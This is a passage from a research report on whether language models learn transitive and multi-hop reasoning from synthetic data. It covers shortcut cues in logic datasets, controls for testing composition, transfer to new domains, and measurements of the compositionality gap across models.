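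The researchers generated SimpleLogic problems in two ways. The rules-first method picks facts and rules at random, then works out the answers. The labels-first method sets which adjectives are true, then picks rules consistent with those values. Either method can produce any SimpleLogic problem, and the correct way to solve a problem doesn't depend on which method produced it.

| Training data | Test data | 0 steps | 2 steps | 4 steps | 6 steps |
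|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules first | Rules first | 99.9% | 99.7% | 98.3% | 95.5% |
| Rules first | Labels first | 99.8% | 99.3% | 90.4% | 57.3% |
| Labels first | Labels first | 100% | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.0% |
| Labels first | Rules first | 97.3% | 53.0% | 59.5% | 69.2% |
| Both | Both | 99.9% | 99.8% | 98.8% | 95.6% |
| Both | Labels first, modified | 98.1% | 92.5% | 65.8% | 55.2% |

BERT was nearly perfect on problems generated by the same method as its training data, but often close to guessing on problems generated by the other method. Training on problems from both methods did not fix this, because accuracy collapsed again when the researchers slightly changed the labels-first method. The researchers showed that BERT was large enough for the task by setting its weights by hand so that it solved every problem of up to ten steps, but training did not find such a solution.

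The training data included problems of every depth in the second row, so the drop in accuracy as the number of steps grows is not a failure to extrapolate to greater depths. The same model also scored 95.5% on six-step problems generated by the method used for its training data.

BERT used the number of rules in the prompt as one of its cues. Adding a rule can make more statements provable but never fewer, so problems with many rules are more likely to have the answer "true". In the rules-first data, 92.7% of the problems with 80 rules had that answer. Zhang and colleagues built a balanced dataset in which the number of rules, up to 80, no longer predicted the answer. The original rules-first model's accuracy on six-step problems fell from 95.5% to 88.3% on this dataset, which shows that it had relied on the cue. A model trained on the balanced data scored 68.1% on six-step labels-first problems,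 compared with 57.3% for the original model.

Removing every cue by balancing the answers quickly becomes impractical. Suppose a share p of the problems with some feature have the answer "true", where p is more than half. Balancing them means keeping all the false ones and an equal number of true ones, so only a share 2(1 − p) remains. The generator must then produce 1/(2(1 − p)) times as many problems to yield a dataset of the same size.

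| Features of the problem | Share with answer "true" | Problems needed |
|---|---|---|
| 15 facts | 90.8% | 5.5 times as many |
| Also an average rule length in a narrow range | 97.5% | 20 times |
| Also 58 rules | 99.1% | 56 times |

Each added feature makes the answer more predictable and the balancing harder. Some cues may also be too complex to identify. Zhang and colleagues therefore argue that removing them all is infeasible.

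Implication chains are easier to balance than these problems. If the training data include each question in both directions, features of the prompt alone, such as its length or number of links, cannot predict the answer. But cues that depend on both the prompt and the question, such as order of mention, can remain. It is therefore worth also testing the model on chains from a generator that was not used for the training data.

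### Similar controls on newer models

Current models may not fail as BERT did, but a brief search found no study from 2025 or 2026 that repeats the withheld-link test for transitivity on them. The closest recent work either covers logic more broadly or lacks some of the necessary controls.

*JustLogic* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) asked models whether a statement was true, false or uncertain given a paragraph of premises. The "uncertain" statements came from outside the paragraph, so a program could identify them by checking whether they appeared in it. A rule that combined this check with a search for negating phrases scored 79.6% without any reasoning, higher than seven of the ten models tested.

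Chen and colleagues then rescored the models on only the questions that this rule gets wrong.

| | All questions | True or false questions | Questions the rule gets wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 88.8% | 85.1% | 83.2% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 80.9% | 74.2% | 66.2% |
| Llama 3 70B | 64.6% | 47.6% | 49.1% |
| People | 73.0% | 67.9% | 77.8% |

GPT-5.5 drops by 5.6 points, but not all of that is due to the shortcut. About nine in ten of the questions in the last column have the answer "true" or "false", and every model scored lower on those than on questions with the answer "uncertain". GPT-5.5's score in that column is only about two points below its score on all true or false questions. It seems to depend much less on the cue than BERT did on the verbs.

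Separating the scores by answer also shows a strong bias in weaker models. GPT-4o-mini got 94.3% of the questions right when the correct answer was "uncertain" but only 25.3% when it was "true", because it answered "uncertain" about two-thirds of the time.

These results provide little evidence about transitivity in particular, because the step from "if A then B" and "if B then C" to "if A then C" is one of seven argument forms in the dataset and makes up only about 8% of the reasoning steps.

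*The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (Islam, Ameen and Hamid, 2026) tested 16 openly available models on chains of up to 128 if-then rules, asking whether the last item followed from the first. Most scored at or near 100% even at 128 steps. But the correct answer was always "True", so a model could score 100% without using the rules.

Islam and colleagues also gave the models five-step chains with an added premise that contradicted an item in the middle, and counted only "Indeterminate" as correct. All seven models without special training for reasoning scored about 0%, although they had been perfect on the 128-step chains. The best reasoning model scored 72.5%. A habit of answering "True" would explain much of this, but the test can't establish it, because contradictory premises imply every statement in classical logic. "True" is therefore defensible, and the prompt did not say how to handle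 contradictions. They acknowledge both points and call for balanced answers.

Removing a link from the middle of the chain would be a clearer test, because the conclusion would then no longer follow. There is some evidence that language models handle such cases poorly. If Alice is taller than Beth and Beth is shorter than Carol, the relative heights of Alice and Carol are unknown, but *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the models it studied do not reliably answer "Unknown".

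### A procedure for testing a claim of composition

Someone who has trained a model on short chains can run the following checks. Only the third requires more training.

1. Report accuracy for each combination of link labels. Otherwise a model that checks only one link can appear to join two, as BERT did with its 77%. It helps to list the scores of simple rules that look at one link alone.

2. Report accuracy by number of hops. Otherwise success on short implications can pass for success on long ones. Pairs that include the first or last item need a separate score, because the first item of a causal chain never appears as an effect, and a model can answer that it causes everything else. *Relational reasoning and inductive bias in transformers and large language models* found that transformers trained only on neighbouring pairs, with the ordering given in the prompt, relied on memorised end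 items and failed to infer the rest. In a chain of seven items, every pair five or more hops apart includes an end item, so this shortcut can make the longest implications look easy.

3. Retrain the model without one of the links, and then without the other. Otherwise a gain that comes from the combined examples themselves can look like composition. If the links are in the prompt, it is enough to delete one and check that the answer changes to "does not follow". Invented names keep the model from filling the gap from memory.

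4. Shuffle the order of the premises. Otherwise a model that relies on order of mention can appear to follow links. A drop in accuracy needs careful interpretation, because a model that does follow links may also find them harder to locate in a shuffled prompt. A stable score is not always reassuring either. When Chen and colleagues shuffled the premises for GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3 8B, accuracy changed by only about three points, but these were the two weakest models in their main test.

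5. Include chains with one broken link. Otherwise a model that always answers "yes" can appear to follow chains of any length. Replacing a middle link with one that leads to an unrelated item keeps the number of sentences the same. The break should fall in different places, since a model might check only the links next to the items in the question. The prompt should also tell the model to answer "does not follow" when the premises don't settle the question. The strictest way to score this is to count a success only when the model gets both the intact chain and its broken version right. A model that always answers "yes" then scores zero, and one that guesses scores 25%.

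## Testing transfer to new domains

A model that follows implication chains about invented names may still fail to apply the same rule to tax law or medicine. Researchers usually test for transfer by fine-tuning a model on generated examples and then evaluating it on an existing benchmark not used in training. Scores often rise, but it is harder to tell whether this is because the model applies the trained rule.

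### From stated causes to correlations

Vashishtha and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 300,000 transitivity examples, then tested it on the Corr2Cause benchmark. Each Corr2Cause problem describes the correlations among three to six variables, and the model must decide whether a causal claim follows from them. The claim might be that one variable directly causes another, or that two variables share a cause.

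Corr2Cause differs from the training data in both subject and task. The model first has to work out which causal graphs fit the correlations, a step the transitivity training did not cover. Transitivity can help only after that, for example in finding indirect causes. The graphs are also no larger than those in training, so the benchmark does not test longer chains.

F1 rose from 0.18 to 0.37, higher than GPT-4's 0.29 in the benchmark's original paper. Accuracy rose only from 67% to 70%. Precision, the share of the model's "yes" answers that are right, doubled from 0.14 to 0.28. Recall, the share of true claims that the model accepts, rose from 0.23 to 0.57.

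These measures give different results because few of the claims are true. Judging by the published scores, about 155 in every 1,000 questions have the answer "yes". The table uses that figure to estimate, to the nearest ten, how many "yes" answers each model got right and wrong per 1,000 questions.

| Model | Right "yes" answers | Wrong "yes" answers | F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, no extra training | 40 | 220 | 0.18 | 67% |
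| Llama, trained on d-separation | 40 | 180 | 0.20 | 70% |
| Llama, trained on transitivity | 90 | 230 | 0.37 | 70% |
| GPT-4 | 70 | 280 | 0.29 | 64% |
| Always "no" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 84.5% |
| Always "yes" | 155 | 845 | 0.27 | 15.5% |

Accuracy counts all 1,000 answers, so accepting 50 more true claims can add at most five percentage points. The same 50 claims make a large difference to F1 because it leaves out correct "no" answers.

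Accuracy and F1 can both mislead. A model that always answered "no" would have higher accuracy than every real model in the table, and one that always answered "yes" would nearly match GPT-4 on F1. Precision is more informative. Accepting claims at random would give a precision of about 0.155, and the original Llama did no better. The transitivity training almost doubled its precision, so it had learned something about which claims are true. Still, nearly three in four of its "yes" answers were wrong.

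The run on d-separation, a different causal rule, also trained Llama on yes-or-no questions about causal graphs, but F1 hardly changed. Practice with the question format therefore probably doesn't explain the gain from transitivity. This is only a rough control, though, because the run used just 175,000 examples.

Vashishtha and colleagues report that transitivity training helped most on questions such as whether one variable is a "parent" (a direct cause) of another. They suggest the model got better at telling direct causes from indirect ones. That is plausible, but recognising a direct cause doesn't require joining links, so accuracy on indirect causes, broken down by number of hops, would be a better test of transitivity.

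### A different rule in a different notation

The d-separation rule uses a causal graph to determine whether two variables are independent given the values of others. If A causes B and B causes C, A and C are independent given B. If A and C both cause B, knowing B's value makes A and C dependent. Vashishtha and colleagues tested the Llama model trained on this rule on the d-separation questions in CLEAR, a benchmark of 20 tasks about causal graphs.

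Accuracy rose from 60% to 70% on yes-or-no questions and from 33% to 50% on multiple-choice questions, a format the training did not include. GPT-4 scored 63.33% and 36.67%, respectively. These figures come from the paper's results table, but its introduction gives the yes-or-no baseline as 30%, which would make the gain 40 points instead of 10.

The test may also be very small, since GPT-4's scores exactly match 19 and 11 right answers out of 30. If each part has 30 questions, Llama's gain on the yes-or-no part is three more right answers.

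The training questions described graphs in sentences such as "X causes Y", while CLEAR lists arrows such as "C->V". So the result is some evidence that a model can learn a rule in one notation and use it in another, but not evidence about transitivity.

### Training on many rules at once

Morishita, Morio and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs via Principled Synthetic Logic Corpus*, trained language models on a much broader range of logic. Their program generated 100,000 deduction problems that used about 50 rules and took one to eight steps. One rule is the syllogism, here meaning the transitivity of implication. The program filled in the statements with random words from a vocabulary of about 100,000, so that known facts would not help. It also added distractors, such as premises that almost support a conclusion but lack a condition.

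They trained two Llama 3.1 models to write out the steps and a verdict, then tested them on 31 outside benchmarks.

| Benchmarks | 8B before | 8B after | 70B before | 70B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 42.8 | 52.2 | 57.4 | 66.1 |
| Natural language inference | 65.4 | 70.7 | 73.7 | 76.1 |
| Maths | 39.6 | 43.2 | 60.0 | 63.3 |
| Coding | 35.4 | 38.0 | 46.2 | 52.4 |
| Commonsense, science and reading | 60.7 | 61.5 | 67.7 | 68.5 |
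| MMLU (exam questions) | 65.3 | 65.5 | 78.7 | 79.5 |

The gains were largest on logic, the area closest to the training data. Calanzone and colleagues similarly expected their semantic loss to generalize only where the domains overlap enough. Scores that depend mainly on knowledge barely changed, which makes sense because a model can't learn real facts from invented ones. The training also helped with a kind of reasoning it did not cover. On AbductionRules, where the model must guess a missing premise, the 70B model's score rose from 84.0 to 95.7.

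Narrower training data transferred less. Training on the RuleTaker problems, which use two rules and up to five steps, raised the 8B model's average logic score by only 4.0 points. Training on PARARULE-Plus, a similar dataset, raised it by 0.9 points.

Training on invented facts can also make a model forget real ones. Training the 8B model on PARARULE-Plus with an ordinary optimizer lowered its average over all benchmarks from 47.9 to 43.5. With a training method that keeps the weights close to their original values, the average was 48.1. Anyone training a model this way should therefore check general benchmarks as well as logical ones.

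Morishita and colleagues also retrained the 8B model with one feature of the data removed at a time.

| Training data | Logic average |
|---|---|
| None | 42.8 |
| Full dataset | 52.2 |
| One-step problems only | 51.5 |
| Two rules instead of about 50 | 50.4 |
| No distractors | 49.9 |
| Vocabulary of 100 words | 52.2 |
| One wording per logical formula | 52.2 |

Training on one-step problems alone produced 8.7 of the 9.4 points gained on logic, so practice with multi-step chains contributed little to the improvement on outside benchmarks. Such practice might still help with long problems, but we can't tell from these averages because they aren't broken down by number of steps.

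The comparison does not isolate transitivity either. The one-step data still include the transitivity rule, because a problem solved by one syllogism counts as one step even though it joins two implications. Removing only the syllogisms and any longer problems that chain implications would test transitivity more directly.

Removing the distractors cost the most, 2.3 points. This fits the need for examples in which the conclusion does not follow.

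More recent studies have found similar gains in smaller models. *LogiNumSynth* (2025) reports that fine-tuning Qwen3-1.7B on generated problems that mix logic with arithmetic raised its score by 10.2 points on FOLIO, a set of logic problems in fairly natural English. *Dissecting Logical Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) reports that performance was about 10% lower on problems of 16 to 19 steps, which were not in the training data, than on problems of 12 to 15 steps.

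### Reinforcement learning on invented people

The studies above used supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce given answers or solutions. *Learning from Synthetic Data Improves Multi-hop Reasoning* (Kabra, Yin and colleagues, 2026) mainly used reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own steps and is rewarded for a correct final answer. One of the paper's datasets, PhantomWiki, describes worlds of 25 invented people and contains questions such as "Who is the nephew of the friend of the person whose hobby is birdwatching?" These questions take one to nine hops. The other three datasets contain arithmetic problems, family relationships, and puzzles about truth-tellers and liars.

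The researchers then tested the models on five multi-hop benchmarks built from Wikipedia or related data, with the necessary text in the prompt. Training on any of the four datasets improved results on all five. Training on PhantomWiki raised the F1 of Qwen3-0.6B, the smallest model, by between 56% and 131% of its original value.

Two controls used HotpotQA, a benchmark of two-hop questions. One rewarded the model only for putting its answer in the right format. The other used supervised fine-tuning on worked arithmetic solutions.

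| Training | Qwen3-0.6B, F1 | Qwen3-1.7B, F1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.36 | 0.59 |
| Reward for format only | 0.38 | 0.64 |
| Supervised, arithmetic | 0.40 | 0.58 |
| Reinforcement learning, arithmetic | 0.48 | 0.67 |

Supervised training raised the smaller model's accuracy on new arithmetic problems from 2% to 77% but had little effect on HotpotQA, so a high score on the trained task is weak evidence of transfer. Kabra and colleagues conclude that supervised training can overfit to the synthetic task. But they used supervised training only on arithmetic, and Morishita and colleagues found that supervised training on logic did transfer.

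Kabra and colleagues also conclude that format training does not help the Qwen3 models. This fits the results for the smaller model, but format training produced 0.05 of the larger model's 0.07 gain on HotpotQA. The standard errors are about 0.02, so the split is uncertain, but format training could account for much of the gain.

They attribute the rest to a general skill of combining knowledge. As evidence, they report that the models' written reasoning contained more of the correct intermediate answers as training went on, and that the models improved on new synthetic questions harder than any in training. But training on the puzzles about liars also improved benchmark scores, even though those puzzles don't involve following relations from one person to another, so some of the benefit may come from more careful written reasoning in general. Training on one-hop PhantomWiki questions alone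 would help separate the two explanations.

### New names, new wording and new relations

A new domain can differ from the training data in its names, wording or relation, and a model that handles one of these changes may fail on another.

Pretrained models usually handle new names more easily than other changes. When Morishita and colleagues cut the training vocabulary to 100 words, the average logic score did not fall. A model trained from scratch may be much more fragile. For example, the small model with rotary encoding fell to chance on longer names.

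New wording can hurt a model's performance even when the facts stay the same. Yao, Cen and colleagues (2025), in *Your Language Model May Think Too Rigidly*, fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B on arithmetic problems that listed the premises in the order needed to solve them. The model then did much worse when the premises came in random or reverse order. Adding copies of the problems with reordered premises and irrelevant sentences to the training data made it far more robust. The researchers left paraphrasing for future work, so their result covers only some kinds of rewording.

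A change of scenario can also affect performance. *MIRAGE* (2024) asked models to infer a rule from examples and apply it in either the same scenario or a different one. They did best when the scenarios matched, even after fine-tuning.

A new relation raises a different problem, because the rule the model was trained on may not hold for it. "Is older than" is transitive, like "causes", but "is a friend of" is not, so a model that applies the rule to friendship will give wrong answers.

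### Where transitivity should not apply

Suppose Ana is a friend of Beth and Beth is a friend of Cara. Ana and Cara may or may not be friends, so the correct answer to "Is Ana a friend of Cara?" is that the premises don't determine it. If we replace "a friend of" with "the mother of" throughout, the correct answer is no, because Ana would be Cara's grandmother.

To answer PhantomWiki's questions, a model must follow friendships without assuming that they are transitive. Finding a friend of a friend takes two hops, but that person is not necessarily a friend of the first person.

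Causal chains are harder to judge, because "causes" is sometimes transitive and sometimes not. *ReCo* (2022) describes two ways in which such chains fail:

- In a threshold effect, the first cause is too weak to set off the second. A shower raises a river, and a rising river can flood a town, but a shower that raises it by a centimetre won't cause a flood.
- In scene drift, the two links hold in different circumstances. A power cut at night stops an office lift, and a stopped lift traps passengers during the day, but the power cut at night traps nobody.

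Vashishtha and colleagues assume stability, which rules out cases like the shower. Stability means that if one variable has no effect on another, this remains true for every probability distribution the causal model allows. The shower has no effect on flooding only because it is small, so the assumption fails in this case.

Causes that only make their effects more likely also weaken along a chain. Suppose each event raises the probability of the next from 40% to 60%, and each depends only on the one before it. The first event then raises the probability of the third from 48% to 52%, because the effects of the two links multiply (0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04). After five links, the difference is only about 0.03 percentage points. The first event, A, still has some effect on the last, F, but "A causes F" would be a poor guide to whether F will happen.

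People may stop calling an event a cause of its distant effects even when every link in the chain holds. *Graded Causation and Defaults* (2013) discusses a version of an 1877 Irish case in which a match ignites rum aboard a ship, the ship burns, the insurer loses a fortune, and a ruined insurance executive kills himself. The law would not hold whoever lit the match responsible for the suicide. Philosophers disagree about whether causation is transitive. Training labels therefore need a definition of "cause" that makes clear whether it means any causal influence, a useful prediction, or responsibility.

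### Testing for over-application

Training on a single transitive relation cannot teach a model to apply transitivity only to transitive relations. Every chain in the transitivity data of Vashishtha and colleagues uses "causes", so a model can fit the data equally well by learning that causation is transitive or that all relations are transitive. Broken and reversed chains don't distinguish between these two rules, because they use the same relation.

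The transitivity training hardly changed the share of false claims that Llama accepted on Corr2Cause, which was roughly a quarter both before and after. This is mildly reassuring, but all of those claims are still about causes.

In *Understanding the Logical Capabilities of Large Language Models via Out-of-Context Representation Learning*, Shaki, La Malfa and colleagues (2025) added new symbols to Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B and trained only the models' internal representations of those symbols, using statements such as "a is smaller than b". Their transitivity data had the familiar problem that every answer was "yes". Adding examples that balanced the answers raised Llama's average accuracy over several logical properties from 45% to 65%. But the three relations they used (smaller than, equal to and a proper subset of) are all transitive, so the study does not measure whether the models wrongly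 apply transitivity to relations that lack it.

Pretrained models respond to some cues about whether transitivity applies. *Relational reasoning and inductive bias in transformers and large language models* found that they made more transitive inferences when the prompt suggested that the items lay along a line than when it suggested a circle, where transitivity fails. These models had no special training on chains, and such training might make them less sensitive to these cues.

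A brief search found no study that trained a model on transitive chains and then measured whether it over-applied the rule to other relations, though one may exist. Existing benchmarks contain suitable material for such a test. For example, Morishita and colleagues reproduce a problem from the LogicNLI benchmark in which mice are afraid of wolves and wolves are afraid of cats. It does not follow that mice are afraid of cats, but the question in that problem is about something else.

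A trainer can run the missing test by keeping the names and the order of the sentences fixed and changing only the relation. For "Ana … Ben" and "Ben … Cara", the correct answers about Ana and Cara are:

| Relation | Correct answer |
|---|---|
| is older than | Yes |
| is a friend of | The premises do not settle it |
| is the mother of | No |

The model should answer these questions before and after training, because it may already over-apply the rule. If it accepted 10% of the conclusions about friends before training and 40% after, the training has made it worse, and tests on transitive chains would not reveal this. Adding such questions to the training data may help, but the test should then use relations that the training left out. Otherwise, the model could pass by memorising which relation words call for "yes".

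## Measuring how often models fail to combine facts they know

When a model gets a two-hop question wrong, it may lack one of the facts, or it may have both and fail to combine them. The compositionality gap isolates the second cause by counting failures only on questions whose single hops the model answers correctly. It is a useful baseline for training on short chains because it measures how often models fail at two hops without such training.

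Press, Zhang and colleagues (2023) introduced the measure in *Measuring and Narrowing the Compositionality Gap in Language Models*. They asked GPT-3 models two-hop questions about celebrities and other encyclopedic topics, and found that the gap did not shrink as the models grew. Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) note in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* that the gap persisted up to 175 billion parameters. Press and colleagues narrowed it with a prompting method called self-ask, in which the model writes a follow-up question, answers it, and uses that answer for the original question. For example, if asked "Who is the mother of the singer of 'Superstition'?", the model would first ask itself who sang the song and answer that.

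### Computing the gap

Suppose a trainer asks a model 1,000 two-hop questions and also asks each hop separately. The model gets the first hop right on 800 questions, the second hop right on 800, and both hops right on 600. On those 600 questions, it gets the two-hop answer right 360 times and wrong 240 times, so the gap is 40%. The other 400 questions don't count, because a wrong answer there may only mean that the model lacked a fact.

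*Composition Collapse* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) uses the term differently and describes the gap as the drop from single-hop to multi-hop accuracy. If the model in the example gets none of the other 400 questions right, its accuracy drops by 44 percentage points, from 80% to 36%. But 20 of those points don't come from failing to combine known facts. The model knows both facts for only 60% of the questions, so its accuracy would drop from 80% to 60% even if it combined known facts perfectly.

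The denominator can also cause confusion. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (Khandelwal and Pavlick, 2025) defines the gap as a proportion of examples, which a reader could take to mean 240 out of 1,000, or 24%. The paper's results instead divide by the number of questions where the model got both hops right, which would give 240 out of 600, or 40%.

### Right answers that need no combining

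A model can answer a two-hop question correctly without combining facts, either because it memorised the answer or because the subject and the answer often appear together in its training text. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tests small models on 20 chains, including one from the Eiffel Tower to France to Paris. A model can get from the Eiffel Tower to Paris without using France. Questions like this make failures to combine facts look rarer than they are.

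Suppose that 90 of the 360 right answers in the example came from such associations. Without those questions, 270 of the remaining 510 answers are right, and the gap rises from 40% to 47%.

One way to detect direct answers is to look for the bridge entity inside the model. Khandelwal and Pavlick used the logit lens, which reads a model's intermediate layers as if they were its output. When Llama 3 3B translated the opposite of an English word into Spanish, the English opposite appeared in the middle layers before the Spanish word. When the same model gave the birth year of a film's director, the director's name did not appear, even if the answer was right.

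Most examples clearly followed one pattern or the other, and which one they followed was only weakly related to accuracy. The direct route was more common on tasks where adding one fixed vector to the model's representation of the input gives roughly the representation of the answer. The logit lens can miss a bridge entity that the model represents in some other form, but a second method for decoding the model's representations gave similar results. Models often seem to answer two-hop questions correctly without first identifying the bridge entity.

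Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, looked for each hop separately in Llama 2 models, using 45,595 two-hop prompts such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is". Their tests worked as follows:

1. For the first hop, they replaced another song, such as "Thriller", with "Superstition" and checked whether the internal trace of Stevie Wonder's name became stronger. It did in about 70% of cases.
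2. For the second hop, they strengthened that trace artificially and checked whether the model's answer moved closer to the one it gives when the prompt names Stevie Wonder. It did in about 60% of cases.

Both tests succeeded in about 40% of cases, compared with 25% expected by chance. But the first-hop test succeeded in about 70% of cases and the second-hop test in about 60%, so both would succeed in about 42% of cases if the two results were independent. The rate also varied widely by question type, with both tests succeeding in more than 80% of cases for up to 23% of the 52 types.

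SOCRATES, a later dataset, is designed to exclude questions that a model can answer by a shortcut. Yu and colleagues point out that success on it varies widely by type of bridge entity, even when the model knows both facts. A test that mostly uses countries as bridge entities could therefore give a very different gap from one that mostly uses years. Khandelwal and Pavlick found a similar spread across their 18 tasks, which include arithmetic and word puzzles. Llama 3 3B failed on 20% to 100% of the combinations whose parts it could solve, depending on the task.

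*Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) fine-tuned models on invented facts, then tested whether the models could combine them. The facts were invented so that the models could not rely on associations from earlier training.

### Facts that a model recalls only some of the time

Unreliable recall, by contrast, makes the gap look larger. A model may answer a single-hop question correctly once, perhaps by luck, and then fail to recall the fact when a longer question depends on it. That counts towards the gap even though the model failed to recall a fact rather than to combine facts.

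Yu and colleagues dealt with this by checking more strictly whether models knew the facts. They asked about each fact in several wordings and kept a question only if the model answered correctly every time and also answered each sub-question correctly. Compared with checking the sub-questions alone, this stricter check excluded 15 to 44% of the cases and lowered the overall failure rate by 2.5 to 9.8 percentage points, depending on the model.

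Their 390 test questions concern the dates of historical events, and a question's depth is the number of facts it requires. At depth 2, the model must identify which of two events came first. At greater depths, it might have to put several events in order or pick out those within a given period. Most of these facts can be looked up independently, so the questions are not chains with a bridge entity. The prompt also allowed the model to write one to four sentences before answering, so the results do not measure purely latent reasoning.

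Three models with similar knowledge of the single facts did very differently at depth 2:

| Model | Stable single facts | Failures at depth 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 87.7% | 0 of 17 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 89.9% | 3 of 25 |
| DeepHermes 3 | 88.0% | 9 of 19 |

DeepHermes failed 47% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing between two events. Yu and colleagues connect this failure rate to its training, which taught it to imitate written reasoning, whereas Qwen3 learned from rewards for correct answers. The two models also differ in architecture and data, so this comparison cannot isolate the cause. The samples are also small enough that a model with no failures in 17 questions could still have a true failure rate of nearly 20%, so the difference between the two Qwen models may be due to chance.

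Under a strict check, other problems can look like missing knowledge. Before any training to follow instructions, Llama 3 8B had no stable facts on this test, probably because it did not follow the required answer format. Yu and colleagues conclude that it lacked the knowledge, but the facts include well-known ones such as the start of the French Revolution and the year of the Wright brothers' first flight.

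Yu and colleagues examined 251 cases in which a model passed both checks but still got the combined question wrong. They judged 72% of these to be real failures to combine facts and the rest to be scoring or formatting problems.

### Training at some depths and testing at others

Yu and colleagues also ran an experiment close to this report's main question. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with reinforcement learning on questions of certain depths, then measured how often it failed at every depth, counting only questions whose facts it knew.

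| Depths in training | Depth 2 | Depth 4 | Depth 6 | Depth 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.0% | 69.8% | 78.9% | 81.1% |
| 2 and 4 | 4.2% | 24.5% | 59.5% | 74.2% |
| 2, 4 and 6 | 4.0% | 24.1% | 52.4% | 76.9% |
| 2, 4 and 6, heavier training | 0.0% | 8.5% | 27.9% | 71.9% |
| 2, 4, 6 and 8, heavier training | 0.0% | 7.8% | 20.6% | 36.0% |

The model's knowledge of the single facts hardly changed, so the training mainly improved how it combined them. Most of the improvement was at the trained depths. Training on depths 2 and 4 reduced failures by 45 percentage points at depth 4, by 19 at depth 6 and by 7 at depth 8. The baseline at depth 8 was measured on only 37 questions, so the 7-point change could easily be noise.

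The clearest evidence is in the fourth row, where the model did much worse at depth 8, which it wasn't trained on, than an accumulation of independent errors would predict. After heavier training on depths up to 6, it succeeded on 91.5% of questions at depth 4. If each additional fact were as easy to handle as the earlier ones, it should succeed on 0.915², or 84%, at depth 8, and fail on 16%. It failed on 72%. Putting events in order may require comparing every pair, and eight events have 28 pairs where four have six, but even then the expected failure rate is only about 34%.

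Adding depth-8 questions to the training data halved the failures at that depth. The model could therefore learn to answer such questions, but training on shallower ones did not teach it to do so. The result covers only one training method and one kind of question. Yu and colleagues updated only a small set of added weights, and they acknowledge that full fine-tuning might transfer better.

The training method made a large difference. When training on the same questions of depths 2 and 4, rewarding correct answers cut failures at depth 4 from 69.8% to 24.5%. Teaching the model to reproduce correct answers cut them only to 63.8%, and teaching it to reproduce written reasoning raised them to 76.9%. Kabra and colleagues saw a similar contrast between reinforcement learning and supervised training.

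### The gap in larger and newer models

Khandelwal and Pavlick measured the gap in a range of models on four tasks, with 100 examples of each. The tasks were to translate a word's opposite into Spanish, add 100 to a number and double the result, name the capital of the country where a park lies, and give the birth year of a book's author.

| Model | Compositionality gap |
|---|---|
| Llama 3 1B | 72% |
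| Llama 3 405B | 39% |
| OLMo 2 1B | 74% |
| OLMo 2 32B | 49% |
| GPT-4o | 49% |
| o4-mini (reasons in writing) | 18% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 41% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasons in writing) | 31% |

The gap shrinks as models get larger in both the Llama and OLMo families, but by smaller and smaller amounts. It did not shrink between the 70-billion-parameter Llama and the instruction-tuned 405-billion-parameter Llama.

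Part of the gap in this table may come from models failing to work out what the task is. The main prompts contain no written question, only ten examples of an input with its output. From a list of book titles and years, the model has to infer that it should give the author's birth year and not, say, the year of publication. An error here would count as a failure to combine facts, and such errors might explain why models that reason in writing still had a gap.

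Very small models also have this problem with ordinary questions. The three models in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* have between one and two billion parameters. They answered nearly all the single-hop questions correctly, but only 11 or 12 of the 20 two-hop questions in their first wording. When they were wrong, they typically gave the bridge entity, such as "Denmark" for the capital of Hamlet's country. This fits what Yang and colleagues found inside Llama 2, where larger models were better at the first hop but not the second. Wording also affected which questions a model answered correctly. Gemma 3 1B got 11 right in each of two wordings, but only nine of those questions were the same.

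*Implicit Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) repeats the common view that scale alone does not close the gap. Recent results from frontier models make the picture less settled, although they cannot separate scale from changes in training. In January 2026, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research (an AI safety organisation), reported how often models answer questions without any written steps:

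| Model | Two hops | Three hops |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

These accuracies give only an upper limit on the gap, because a model can also miss a question when it lacks one of the facts. Gemini 3 Pro's gap at two hops is 40% if it knew both facts every time, and smaller if some of its errors came from missing facts. Similarly, Opus 4's gap is at most 69%. These limits assume that few of the right answers came from guesses or shortcuts.

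Three-hop scores are close to what repeated two-hop reasoning would give. A three-hop question requires two joins. If each join succeeded 60% of the time, independently, Gemini 3 Pro would get 36% of three-hop questions right, and it got 34%. The same calculation gives about 10% for Opus 4, which got 7%. If the pattern continued, Gemini 3 Pro would answer about one in five four-hop questions correctly.

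Newer models can probably combine more facts without written steps. In informal tests, GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, answered some questions of four or five hops this way, while GPT-5.6 Sol managed about two or three. These tests used a few handwritten questions, so they give only a rough idea of the improvement.

Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* tests 14 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.5, on 43 benchmarks without letting them write out their reasoning. It measures a question's difficulty by how long a person needs to solve it, not by the number of hops, so readers cannot convert its results into a compositionality gap.

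### Failing with both facts in the prompt

A much simpler test gives a far worse result. Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained 64 models from scratch, with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters, on one or two trillion tokens of filtered and partly rewritten web text. He then gave them a two-hop task with every fact in the prompt:

- Three sentences each give a person's year of birth.
- Three more sentences each say that another person was born in the same year as one of the first three.
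- The question asks for the birth year of one of the people in the second group.

The names and years are random, and guessing among the three years gives 33.3% accuracy. The 8-billion-parameter transformers scored about 50%, and every other model scored within five percentage points of guessing. With 500 tokens of unrelated text among the sentences, the largest transformers lost most of their advantage.

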